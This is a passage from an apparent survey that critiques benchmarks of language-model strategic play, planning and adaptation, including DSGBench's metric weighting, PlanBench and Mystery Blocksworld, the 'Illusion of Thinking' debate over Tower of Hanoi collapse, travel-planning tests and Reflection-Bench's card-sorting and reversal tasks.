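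Gemini leads in planning, GPT-4o in social reasoning and team collaboration, DeepSeek in adaptive learning, and Llama-3.1-70B in real-time decision-making.

Comparing one model's scores across dimensions is riskier than comparing different models' scores on the same dimension, because each dimension has its own metrics, with their own minimums and maximums. GPT-4o's lowest score is 34.3 for team collaboration, but no other model scored higher on that dimension. Its 40.5 for real-time decision-making ranks fifth out of six. A human baseline for each dimension would help readers compare scores across dimensions.

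Llama-3.1-8B instead got zeros because it couldn't follow the instructions well enough to produce valid actions in some scenarios. A model that wrote a sound plan in the wrong format would get the same zero as a model with no plan. "Not measured" would be a more accurate entry, especially since the zeros also count toward the overall score as though they were evidence about planning.

### Do the labels fit?

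In StarCraft, the score for "real-time decision-making" counts actions per minute and effective actions per minute, although the name implies good decisions under time pressure. A model that replies quickly can submit more actions, whether or not they are wise. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4o on this dimension by 52.3 to 40.5 despite being older and generally weaker, which suggests that the score rewards fast replies.

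The estimated running times only partly support that explanation. In Street Fighter III, the matches took about 15 hours for Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, and about 20 hours for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which scored lower. But in StarCraft, Llama-3.1-70B took the longest, at 180 hours compared with 90 for GPT-4o. These estimates multiply the number of rounds by the average time per reply, so a long total could mean slow replies or more rounds. Finding out how much of the ranking comes from speed would require rerunning the matches with equal response times.

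"Adaptive learning" is the dimension that fits its metrics worst. It is meant to capture learning from feedback, but Tang and colleagues score it by win rate and grounding accuracy. An agent that loses its first three matches and wins the next seven seems to have learned, but it has the same 70% win rate as an agent that wins the first seven and loses the last three.

Grounding accuracy is the number of successful "grounding actions" divided by the number attempted, but the paper doesn't define a grounding action. In research on language-model agents, grounding usually means turning a written decision into a command that the environment can carry out, which is closer to following instructions than to learning. The entry for Civilization includes a remark that the metric is "less common for Civ-like games". If this reading is right, a fixed script that learned nothing could score 80 for adaptive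 learning by winning 60% of its matches and issuing only valid commands, assuming the two measures have equal weights.

The Diplomacy metrics also have problems. Betrayal rate is the number of betrayals divided by the player's total number of actions. It is unclear whether that total covers all actions or only diplomatic ones, and the definition includes the note "this needs to be specified". It is also unclear whether a betrayal should raise or lower the score. Either choice is a problem, because how often an agent betrays its allies depends partly on propensity rather than ability. An agent might keep its promises even though it understands the other players perfectly, or break them out of clumsiness.

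Two Diplomacy metrics for team collaboration are the time an agent spends in alliances and that time divided by the length of the game. When all games last equally long, both metrics give the same information, so the score counts one observation twice. The Werewolf metrics have a different weakness, because the survival of a key role also depends on what the other players do.

Some of the labels fit. The share of correct guesses about who is a werewolf measures something close to what most people would call social reasoning. Resources spent, technologies researched and cities founded are plausible signs of planning, though an agent could do all of this by following a memorized opening. But Tang and colleagues don't check the scores against other tests of planning or learning, so the scores are most useful as descriptions of play in these games.

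### What the weights decide

Tang and colleagues don't state how much each dimension contributes to the overall score. However, weights of 25% for planning, 15% for team collaboration and 20% for each of the other three reproduce all six published totals to two decimal places. Other weights are just as defensible, and they change the ranking:

| Weighting | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-70B |
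|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | **56.2** | 54.1 | 53.8 | 47.0 | 45.1 |
| All equal | **53.6** | 53.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 43.9 |
| Social reasoning doubled | 54.7 | **58.1** | 55.1 | 51.3 | 43.3 |
| Only social and adaptive | 62.2 | 68.0 | **68.4** | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Only real-time and social | 54.3 | 61.9 | 57.6 | **63.3** | 53.6 |

With equal weights, Gemini's total is (72.88 + 48.45 + 60.17 + 22.46 + 64.23) / 5 = 53.6, about half a point ahead of GPT-4o. If social reasoning counts double, so that its score is added twice and the sum is divided by six, GPT-4o leads by more than three points. GPT-4o would be slightly ahead even if social reasoning counted for only 22% instead of 20% and the other four dimensions shared the rest equally.

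Five of the six models can come first under some choice of weights. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, wins if only real-time decision-making counts. Some of these choices are extreme, but someone who wanted an agent for fast negotiations might reasonably look only at speed and social reasoning. Which model is best at strategic decision-making here therefore depends on what the model is for.

The published comparison between open and closed models has a simpler problem. Tang and colleagues write that the open models DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B score "significantly lower" than the closed models Gemini and GPT-4o. DeepSeek's 53.75 is only 0.35 below GPT-4o's 54.10, and the standard deviations are 1.72 and 1.14. If each total comes from ten independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

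√((1.72² + 1.14²) / 10) ≈ 0.65

so the gap is about half a standard error, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek also scored almost seven points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. The results do support a gap between DeepSeek and Llama-3.1-70B, but both of those are open.

### Looking at the moves

Scores don't show why an agent played badly, so Tang and colleagues also track its decisions. For each one, the software records the type of action, the state of the game, the opponent's recent actions and the outcome. It also records intermediate goals inferred from the model's written reasoning. An evaluator can then search a long match for the points where things went wrong.

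In one StarCraft example, the agent makes five decisions early in a match. It trains a worker, builds a supply structure, builds another base, trains a second worker and builds a gas extractor. All five help the economy, but none adds a soldier or a defensive building. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent is vulnerable to an early attack and sticks too rigidly to a long-term plan.

The planning metrics would hardly register this mistake, so the record of decisions adds information they miss. The analysis recommends defenses such as a photon cannon, which uses no supply, so building one would leave the supply rate unchanged. It would probably reduce later mineral collection, because its cost could have paid for more workers. It would count as spending, but so does a second base. Win rate isn't one of the planning metrics, so even a lost match would lower the planning score only indirectly.

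It's less clear that the agent made a mistake. The benchmark's game manual lists rapid expansion as a standard opening, and the printed sequence includes no attack or warning of one. An evaluator would need to know what the agent could see at the time and how often the same opening lost.

Two further StarCraft analyses are harder to accept. In one, the agent is criticized for failing to respond to an enemy push and advised to train sentries or immortals, although it had just chosen to train both. In the other, it is criticized for neglecting to expand, although the last of its five listed decisions is to expand to a new location. Trajectories are valuable evidence, but readers can interpret them differently. Before relying on such diagnoses, an evaluator should have several people label the same matches independently and check how often they agree.

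Tang and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. Matches are long, so a trial can take hours or days. There are few scenarios, so it is unclear whether the results extend to other games. And there is no large, standardized collection of trajectories for training agents across games. The estimated running times add up to 240 hours for GPT-4o and 380 hours for Llama-3.1-70B if the matches run one after another. But the more serious weakness seems to be that the metrics may not measure the abilities they are named after, which none of the three limitations addresses.

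### SmartPlay and MAgIC

The earlier benchmarks SmartPlay and MAgIC each report a profile of several abilities. Tang and colleagues are therefore unfair to describe SmartPlay as focusing on "unidimensional capabilities", and to have said the same of MAgIC in the first version of their paper. Both profiles have problems, though, and DSGBench avoids some of them.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *SmartPlay*, used six games, including rock paper scissors, the Tower of Hanoi and a simplified Minecraft, to score nine capabilities. They rated how strongly each game demands each capability, from 1 up to 3 or 4. A model's score for capability *c* is then an average of its game results, weighted by those ratings:

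p(c) = Σ d(c, g) · s(g) / Σ d(c, g)

Here s(g) is the model's result in game *g* relative to a human baseline, and d(c, g) is the rating. All nine scores are therefore different averages of the same few results. If a model improves at the Tower of Hanoi, all nine of its scores go up, including "spatial reasoning" and "understanding the odds".

The planning and reasoning scores can't differ, because each game has the same published rating for both: 1 for the slot-machine game, 1 for rock paper scissors, 3 for the Tower of Hanoi, 2 for the message-carrying game Messenger, 3 for the survival game Crafter and 1 for Minecraft. One 2023 version of GPT-4 gets about 0.70 of human performance on both dimensions. When Wu and colleagues report that a model is weaker at "planning and reasoning", both words refer to the same score. DSGBench, by contrast, uses different metrics for different dimensions.

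*MAgIC* (Xu, Hu et al., 2023) took that approach earlier. It had models play five games against opponents running on GPT-4. In two, players give clues about a secret word and try to identify the player who doesn't have it. In the other three, players split costs, contribute to a common pool, or play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying the others but everyone does badly if all betray. Seven metrics cover judgment, reasoning, deception, self-awareness, cooperation, coordination and rationality.

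Their "rationality" score mostly measures willingness to defect, since it counts how often the agent betrays the other players and how often it contributes the least to the common pool. Game theory usually recommends these choices in a single round, but over several rounds cooperation can be the better choice because other players may return it. Xu and colleagues found that a more "rational" version of GPT-4 won the prisoner's dilemma more often than a version of GPT-3.5 but earned fewer points. Whether GPT-4 played more rationally depends on whether the goal is to beat the other players or to earn a lot of points.

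To test their metrics, Xu and colleagues plotted each model's profile on a radar chart, with one axis per ability, and compared the enclosed area with the model's win rate. Models with larger areas had higher win rates, which the researchers took as validation. But part of the correlation is built in, because some of the metrics are themselves win rates. For example, the cooperation score is the share of cost-splitting games that end in agreement, which is also the win rate for those games.

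The area is also a poor summary. For *n* axes with scores r₁ to rₙ, it is

A = ½ sin(2π/n) · (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁)

so it depends on which abilities happen to be neighbors. Take four abilities with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. In that order the area is 0.5, but in the order 1, 0, 1, 0 it is zero. The paper's headline claim of a more than threefold gap between the strongest and weakest models relies on these areas. The win rates themselves differ less, at 62.1% for OpenAI's o1 and 26.5% for Llama-2-70B.

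### Games a model hasn't seen before

Another drawback of famous games is that material about them may have been in a model's training data. StarCraft and Civilization have large wikis and many strategy guides, so a sensible opening could come from memory instead of planning. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in the Tower of Hanoi. All the models could give the solution from the usual starting position, but most got lost after a few moves, once the disks lay across all three pegs. Wu and colleagues suspect that such positions are rare in the training data.

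One remedy is to pick obscure games. *GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) uses nine games for which strategy explanations are probably rare in models' training data. This protection weakens over time, because a published benchmark can end up in the training data too.

Another approach is to disguise the game. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models games written as formal rules and obscured the wording to see how much the models relied on familiar names and earlier exposure. They also described each game by 40 structural features and checked which were associated with success. Three of the models did well in most settings, though performance fell as the number of game steps grew.

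*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) uses software to generate new games on demand. All are two-player card games with hidden information and strictly opposed interests. New games are hard to memorize, and evaluators can keep producing them as models improve. Evaluators can also adjust the generator's parameters to control what a game requires of players. *GENSTRAT* still provides a profile by breaking performance down along several axes, but it doesn't rely on a fixed set of games. It can't replace all of DSGBench, however, because two players with strictly opposed interests have no reason to form an alliance. Testing team collaboration would need a different kind of game.

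## How is planning tested, and what have the tests found?

A StarCraft match involves so many abilities that a planning score from one is hard to interpret. Psychologists had a similar problem with people, so they used small puzzles in which success seems to depend mostly on choosing the right sequence of moves. Researchers have since given language models some of the same puzzles, along with formal planning problems and realistic tasks such as arranging a trip. On the formal problems, models have gone from near zero to the level of specialist software in a few years. It's often less clear how much of a given success or failure is due to planning.

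### The tower tests

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced the Tower of London test in 1982. A person sees three colored balls on three pegs and a picture of the arrangement to reach. One peg has room for three balls, one for two and one for a single ball. The person moves one ball at a time and tries to match the picture in as few moves as possible. Examiners usually count how many problems the person solves in the minimum number of moves. Some also record extra moves, broken rules and the time before the first move.

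The Tower of Hanoi starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest of *n* disks can move, the other *n* − 1 have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to end up on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore

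M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

because a single disk needs one move. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires more than planning. In Miyake's study of students, performance depended mainly on inhibition. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists several other demands, including breaking the problem into smaller versions of itself and keeping track of the disks. Keeping track is harder for a language model than for a person, because a person can look at the pegs, while a model that has to write out a full list of moves must work out where every disk is at each step. A person or model that has learned the standard method hardly needs to plan.

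### Blocksworld and PlanBench

Computer scientists who work on automated planning define a problem by its initial state, its goal and the available actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "the red block is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Taking action *a* in state *s* produces a new state by the transition rule

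s′ = (s − deletes(a)) ∪ adds(a)

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal is true at the end. Software can check this exactly, and programs called classical planners can search for valid plans. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, also counts constraints such as budgets and deadlines among the defining features of planning.

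*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned problems of this kind into a test for language models. Its main example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build the right stacks. The Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks each. In one of them, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on top of red. Four actions are enough: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 used six, because it also took red off blue and put it on the table. Its plan passes PlanBench's test of plan generation because it reaches the goal, but fails the test of optimal planning because a shorter plan exists.

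PlanBench has eight planning tests. The model's tasks include planning from scratch, predicting the result of some actions, checking somebody else's plan, and replanning after an unexpected change. GPT-4 scored between 28% and 87% across the tests, so its measured planning ability depended a lot on which one an evaluator picked. It did better at replanning (48%) than at planning from scratch (34%).

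A related study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), provides a small human baseline. Fifty people each received one Blocksworld problem, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan. The conditions differed slightly because people chose their final actions from a menu, while models had to write theirs in a format that software could read.

A model might also do well because its training data includes a lot of text about stacking things. PlanBench therefore includes "Mystery Blocksworld", which keeps the rules but changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking becomes "overcome", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and an object "craves" the one it sits on. This doesn't affect a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of the names. GPT-4's success rate fell from 34.3% to 4.3%, and to 2% when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded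 that its successes on the original version probably came from pattern matching rather than reasoning.

However, the renaming also makes the problems harder, because a solver has to remember that "attack" requires "province", "planet" and "harmony". People would probably make more mistakes with those rules too (the fifty in the baseline saw only the ordinary version). *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a Mystery problem, far more than for an ordinary one. A high Mystery score is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't depend on familiar words, but a low score could also reflect the added difficulty. There is further evidence against GPT-4. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery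 problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back into ordinary Blocksworld.

### From GPT-3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1% | not reported |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The first two models saw one solved example before each problem, and the last two saw none. The jump at the end came with reasoning models, which their developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the earliest, still solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. It also cost about $42 per hundred problems, whereas the classical planner Fast Downward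 solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later extended to 2026 models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and software checked every plan.

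| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Newer models exist, but these results already show that a language model can solve hard planning problems without help. Memory of similar problems doesn't explain these results. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized a disguised domain, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from its structure. But in the four domains it never recognized, its total fell only from 141 to 134 when the names changed.

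Results varied widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In the Rovers domain, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A model can therefore be better than a classical planner at one kind of planning and much worse at another, which a single "planning" score would not show. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, not just the shortest. They say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, and use far less computing power for either task.

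### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, before most of those results, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models had a basic weakness. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, a checkers puzzle and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The researchers compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary versions of the same models. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

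Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Around the same point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

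Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the test. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution needs roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

tokens, and a limit of 64,000 leaves room for about 12 disks. Larger puzzles were impossible to answer in full. Some models even wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. This can't be the whole explanation, because eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that merely ran out of space or patience would have made correct moves until it stopped.

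Lawsen's second criticism is stronger. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three, yet Shojaee and colleagues originally counted those cases as failures. They have since removed those cases, and they point out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the length problem, but the model still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. In River Crossing, however, Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat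 that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work. The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of how much planning it takes.

### Finding a plan and carrying it out

The Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case of this. The solution for ten disks is long, but the same simple method produces every move. A solver who knows the method still has to apply it 1,023 times without a slip. If each move is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves:

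| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and usually fail with eight, even though its ability to plan is the same in both cases.

Shojaee and colleagues provide good evidence that this matters. In a further experiment, they wrote the solution method into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that carrying out the method was at least as much of a problem as finding it, since providing the method should have helped if finding it had been the difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues themselves took the result as another sign of weak reasoning.

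Sinha, Arun and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and test execution separately. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15. Models also made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes, so the table's assumption of a constant *p* is too simple. Reasoning models mostly avoided that problem. When models had to complete every step in a single reply, GPT-5 could manage more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

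Writing out a long Tower of Hanoi solution therefore mostly tests sustained execution. That is still worth measuring, because an agent that loses its place halfway through a job won't finish it, but the result shouldn't be called a planning score. Short River Crossing problems are better evidence about planning because there is little to execute. The early River Crossing failures with three pairs may well have been planning failures in those models.

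Changing the answer format doesn't necessarily make the puzzle a test of planning. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were right, though there were few trials. Programs for this puzzle are in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) instead used agents to complete a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. Its harness gave each agent a single step, collected answers until one had a large enough lead in a vote, and threw out replies that showed warning signs. The result is impressive, but it demonstrates error correction rather than planning, because no agent had to plan or execute more than one move.

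### Planning a trip

Real planning problems seldom come with a complete list of rules. TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, asks an agent to plan a trip that fits set dates, a budget and personal preferences. Li and colleagues report that it contains 1,225 requests and gives the agent six tools for searching about four million records, such as flights, restaurants and accommodation. Early models could produce reasonable plans for simple trips, but on more complicated ones they often broke a constraint or missed a better option.

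*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer travel-planning task in which the user can intervene. The agent has 18 tools and must handle more than 40 kinds of travel requirement. A conversation can run to 15 user messages and more than 200,000 tokens. In the hard part of the benchmark, requests are ambiguous, the user asks for repeated revisions, and feasible options may become infeasible.

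Upreti and colleagues report that agents succeeded at most 50% of the time on the easy part and less than 10% of the time on the hardest subsets. These scores date from early 2026, so current agents may do considerably better. Some of the difficulty again comes from the way small chances of failure add up across requirements. If a trip has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, it will meet all ten on only about 60% of trips.

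These scores can't be treated as measures of planning without looking at the trajectories, because an agent can also fail by misreading a flight table, forgetting an earlier message, or not asking what the user meant. Much of the hard part also tests adaptation, since the agent has to change a plan it has already made. *Trip+* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests adaptation further by adding traveler profiles and checking whether the itinerary still fits everything the user has asked for as needs and conditions change. Both benchmarks are more realistic than Blocksworld, but that realism makes them worse at isolating planning.

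Even a simple travel test can produce misleading scores. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested models current in early 2026 on trip-planning questions from Google's Natural Plan benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% and GPT-5.4 scored 5%. The researchers found that the official answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, while OpenAI's models tended to count it only for the city of departure, so most of the 93-point gap may come from this difference in counting.

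### Calling an external planner

La Malfa and colleagues were mainly interested in combining a language model with a classical planner. The model translates a request into a formal language for planning problems, the planner searches for a solution, and the model translates the result back into ordinary language. If the planner reports an error, the model revises its translation and tries again.

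| | Model alone | With classical planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, disguised logistics | 7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, meeting schedules | 85% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Mystery Blocksworld | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard Sokoban | 78% | 20% |

GPT-5.4's 33% is lower than o1-preview's score on Mystery Blocksworld two years earlier, so it is probably a poor measure of GPT-5.4's planning ability. La Malfa and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether each plan matched a reference answer. GPT-5.4's scores changed by up to 12 points when the same plans were judged again, and a valid plan that differed from the reference may have been marked wrong. The size of the improvement from using a planner is therefore uncertain, but a planner can clearly help a lot. It can also hurt performance, as in Sokoban, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did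 far better without one.

When a model uses a separate planner, the planner does the search, so the score depends on whether the model can describe the problem correctly. In an extreme example, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* took Blocksworld plans from Instruct-GPT3, a later version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and gave them to a classical planner to repair. Only 7% of the plans were valid before the repair, and all of them were valid afterwards. A planner could have solved the same problems from scratch, so the 100% is not evidence that Instruct-GPT3 can plan.

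Shojaee and colleagues would exclude tools. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the students understand. Excluding tools is reasonable for a claim about a model but too strict for a claim about an agent, since people who use an agent will normally let it run software, and recognizing that a problem calls for a planner is itself useful. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including the planner, and give the human comparison group the same tools.

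It also matters whether the agent or an engineer decided to use the planner. An agent that chooses a planner from a general set of tools and describes the problem properly has done some of the planning itself. If the harness sends every problem to a planner automatically, an engineer made that decision in advance. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, finds that the contributions of model and harness are generally hard to separate, but here an evaluator can separate them fairly easily by running the same problems with and without the planner and publishing both scores. The score without the planner belongs under "planning" in a profile of the model, while users can judge what the complete agent can do from the score with it.

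## How is adaptation tested, and what have the tests found?

Evaluators use "adaptation" for at least three abilities. For example, an agent that runs a shop may have to notice that a pricing rule has stopped working, explore an unfamiliar market to find out what sells, or recover when a supplier rejects an order. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another.

An agent can also do well on some of the tests without adapting much. A short program that follows the same few instructions in every run can sometimes match a language model's score, so comparing the two helps show whether a high score requires adaptation.

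### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, four reference cards lie on a table: one red triangle, two green crosses, three yellow circles and four blue stars. On each trial, the person gets a new card and matches it to one of the four. The examiner doesn't reveal whether to match by shape, color or number, and says only whether each choice was right. After a while, the rule changes without warning. In this example, it changes from shape to color after trial 12:

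| Trial | Hidden rule | New card | Choice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Shape | Four green circles | Yellow circles (same shape) | Right |
| 13 | Color | One yellow cross | Green crosses (same shape) | Wrong |
| 14 | Color | Three red stars | Blue stars (same shape) | Wrong |
| 15 | Color | Two blue circles | Green crosses (same number) | Wrong |
| 16 | Color | Four yellow triangles | Yellow circles (same color) | Right |

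The person couldn't have avoided the mistake on trial 13, because nothing had signaled a change yet. The mistake on trial 14 is a perseverative error, which means keeping to the old rule after feedback has shown that it no longer works. The mistake on trial 15 came from trying out a new rule, which is what the person should do at that point. An accuracy score counts all three mistakes equally, so it is a poor measure of perseveration.

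A simple program does well on this test. It sorts by one rule until the feedback is "wrong", then moves on to the next of the three rules. It makes at most two mistakes before reaching the right rule, so in a version with 72 trials and six blocks, it would make at most 12 mistakes and score at least 83%. The program can respond to feedback only because its programmer listed the possible rules in advance.

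### Reversal learning

In probabilistic reversal learning, the player chooses repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the reward rates swap without warning.

The better option also fails one time in five, so a single loss doesn't prove that anything has changed. But a loss on that option is four times as likely after a swap (80%) as before it (20%), so each loss multiplies the odds of a swap by four. If the odds start at 1 to 20, they rise to 4 to 20 after one loss, 16 to 20 after two in a row, and 64 to 20 after three. A sensible player would therefore switch after about three losses in a row. Someone who perseverates stays much longer, while someone who switches after every loss overreacts to bad luck.

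### Reflection-Bench

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Bench*, gave both tests to language models, along with five others. They wanted to measure "epistemic agency", which they define as the ability to flexibly construct, adapt and monitor beliefs about a changing environment. They divide it into seven dimensions with one task each:

| Dimension | Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
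| Prediction | Weather prediction | Learn how a sensor reading affects tomorrow's weather |
| Decision-making | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Find a sorting rule that keeps changing |
| Perception | Oddball test | Comment on eight sentences, one of them off topic |
| Memory | N-back | Judge whether a letter matches the one two steps earlier |
| Counterfactual thinking | Iowa gambling task | Pick a deck of cards, see the result, then keep or change the choice |
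| Belief updating | Probabilistic reversal learning | Follow the better option when it switches |
| Meta-reflection | Meta-bandit | Discover that the winning option switches every two trials |

The labels are debatable. Card sorting, for example, appears under "decision-making", although it is a standard test of switching between rules.

Li and colleagues tested 16 models, which are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, at 68.8 out of 100, followed by o1-preview at 66.6 and DeepSeek-R1 at 64.6. These averages leave out the meta-bandit task, which every model failed. GPT-4o averaged 62.6 when prompted to think step by step and 53.0 when it was free to answer in any form. The researchers simulated random play a million times as a baseline, rather than testing humans. They compared models with this baseline on five tasks, and no model beat 95% of the random players on all five.

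In the weather task, a sensor reading of [1,0] meant that the weather would probably stay the same, and [0,1] meant that it would probably change. Li and colleagues ran 44 combinations of model and prompting style twice each. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to think step by step, learned both patterns in both runs, and 39 combinations never learned both in the same run.

In card sorting, average accuracy depended heavily on the rule:

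| Trials | Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80% |
| 13–24 | Color | 44% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26% |
| 37–48 | Shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | Color | 47% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45% |

Li and colleagues call this pattern a "shape sink" because models kept going back to sorting by shape. The models averaged 53% over all six blocks. If the cards were random, a program that always sorted by shape would score about 50%, since it would be right on all 24 shape trials and, by luck, on about a quarter of the other 48. The typical model therefore did little better than a program that ignores feedback. The best two, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81%, which requires responding to feedback but is still below the 83% that the simple rule-switching program is certain to reach.

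An error in the prompt may partly explain the low scores for the number rule. The prompt printed in the paper's appendix gives the third reference card as "circle yellow 1" instead of 3. If the models saw this version, a card with three shapes had no match under the number rule, and a card with one shape had two.

The reversal task has a bigger problem, which is the way it turns choices into a score. Li and colleagues take a moving average of the model's last five choices, treat it as the model's estimate of the payoff probabilities, and give a higher score the closer it is to the true values. But the prompt tells the model to earn as much as possible, and the way to do that is to choose the better option every time, not 80% of the time. Four simple players show the effect, ignoring the few trials around the start and the swap:

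| Player | Choices that pay off | Average error (lower scores better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better option | 80% | 0.20 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 68% | 0.13 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.31 |
| Never changes its choice | 50% | 0.50 |

The player that stays after a win and switches after a loss scores higher than the perfect player, although it earns less and remembers only its last result. Li and colleagues found that most models followed roughly this strategy. They also write that models scoring above 60 showed adaptive belief updating. But the paper doesn't specify the largest possible error, and the coin flipper would average about 60 if that maximum is 0.8 and nearly 70 if it is 1. Scores below 50 are more informative, since the five models in that range visibly stuck with the old option after the swap.

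The meta-bandit task is harder to pass by reacting only to the last result. One option always gives a reward and the other never does, and they swap every two trials. A player that switches after each loss wins only half the time, because it is always one trial late. No model learned the pattern, even after 20 blocks. A program written to choose left, left, right, right would get a perfect score, but only if its programmer knew the pattern in advance. An evaluator can prevent this by varying the interval between swaps.

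### Holding back the old response

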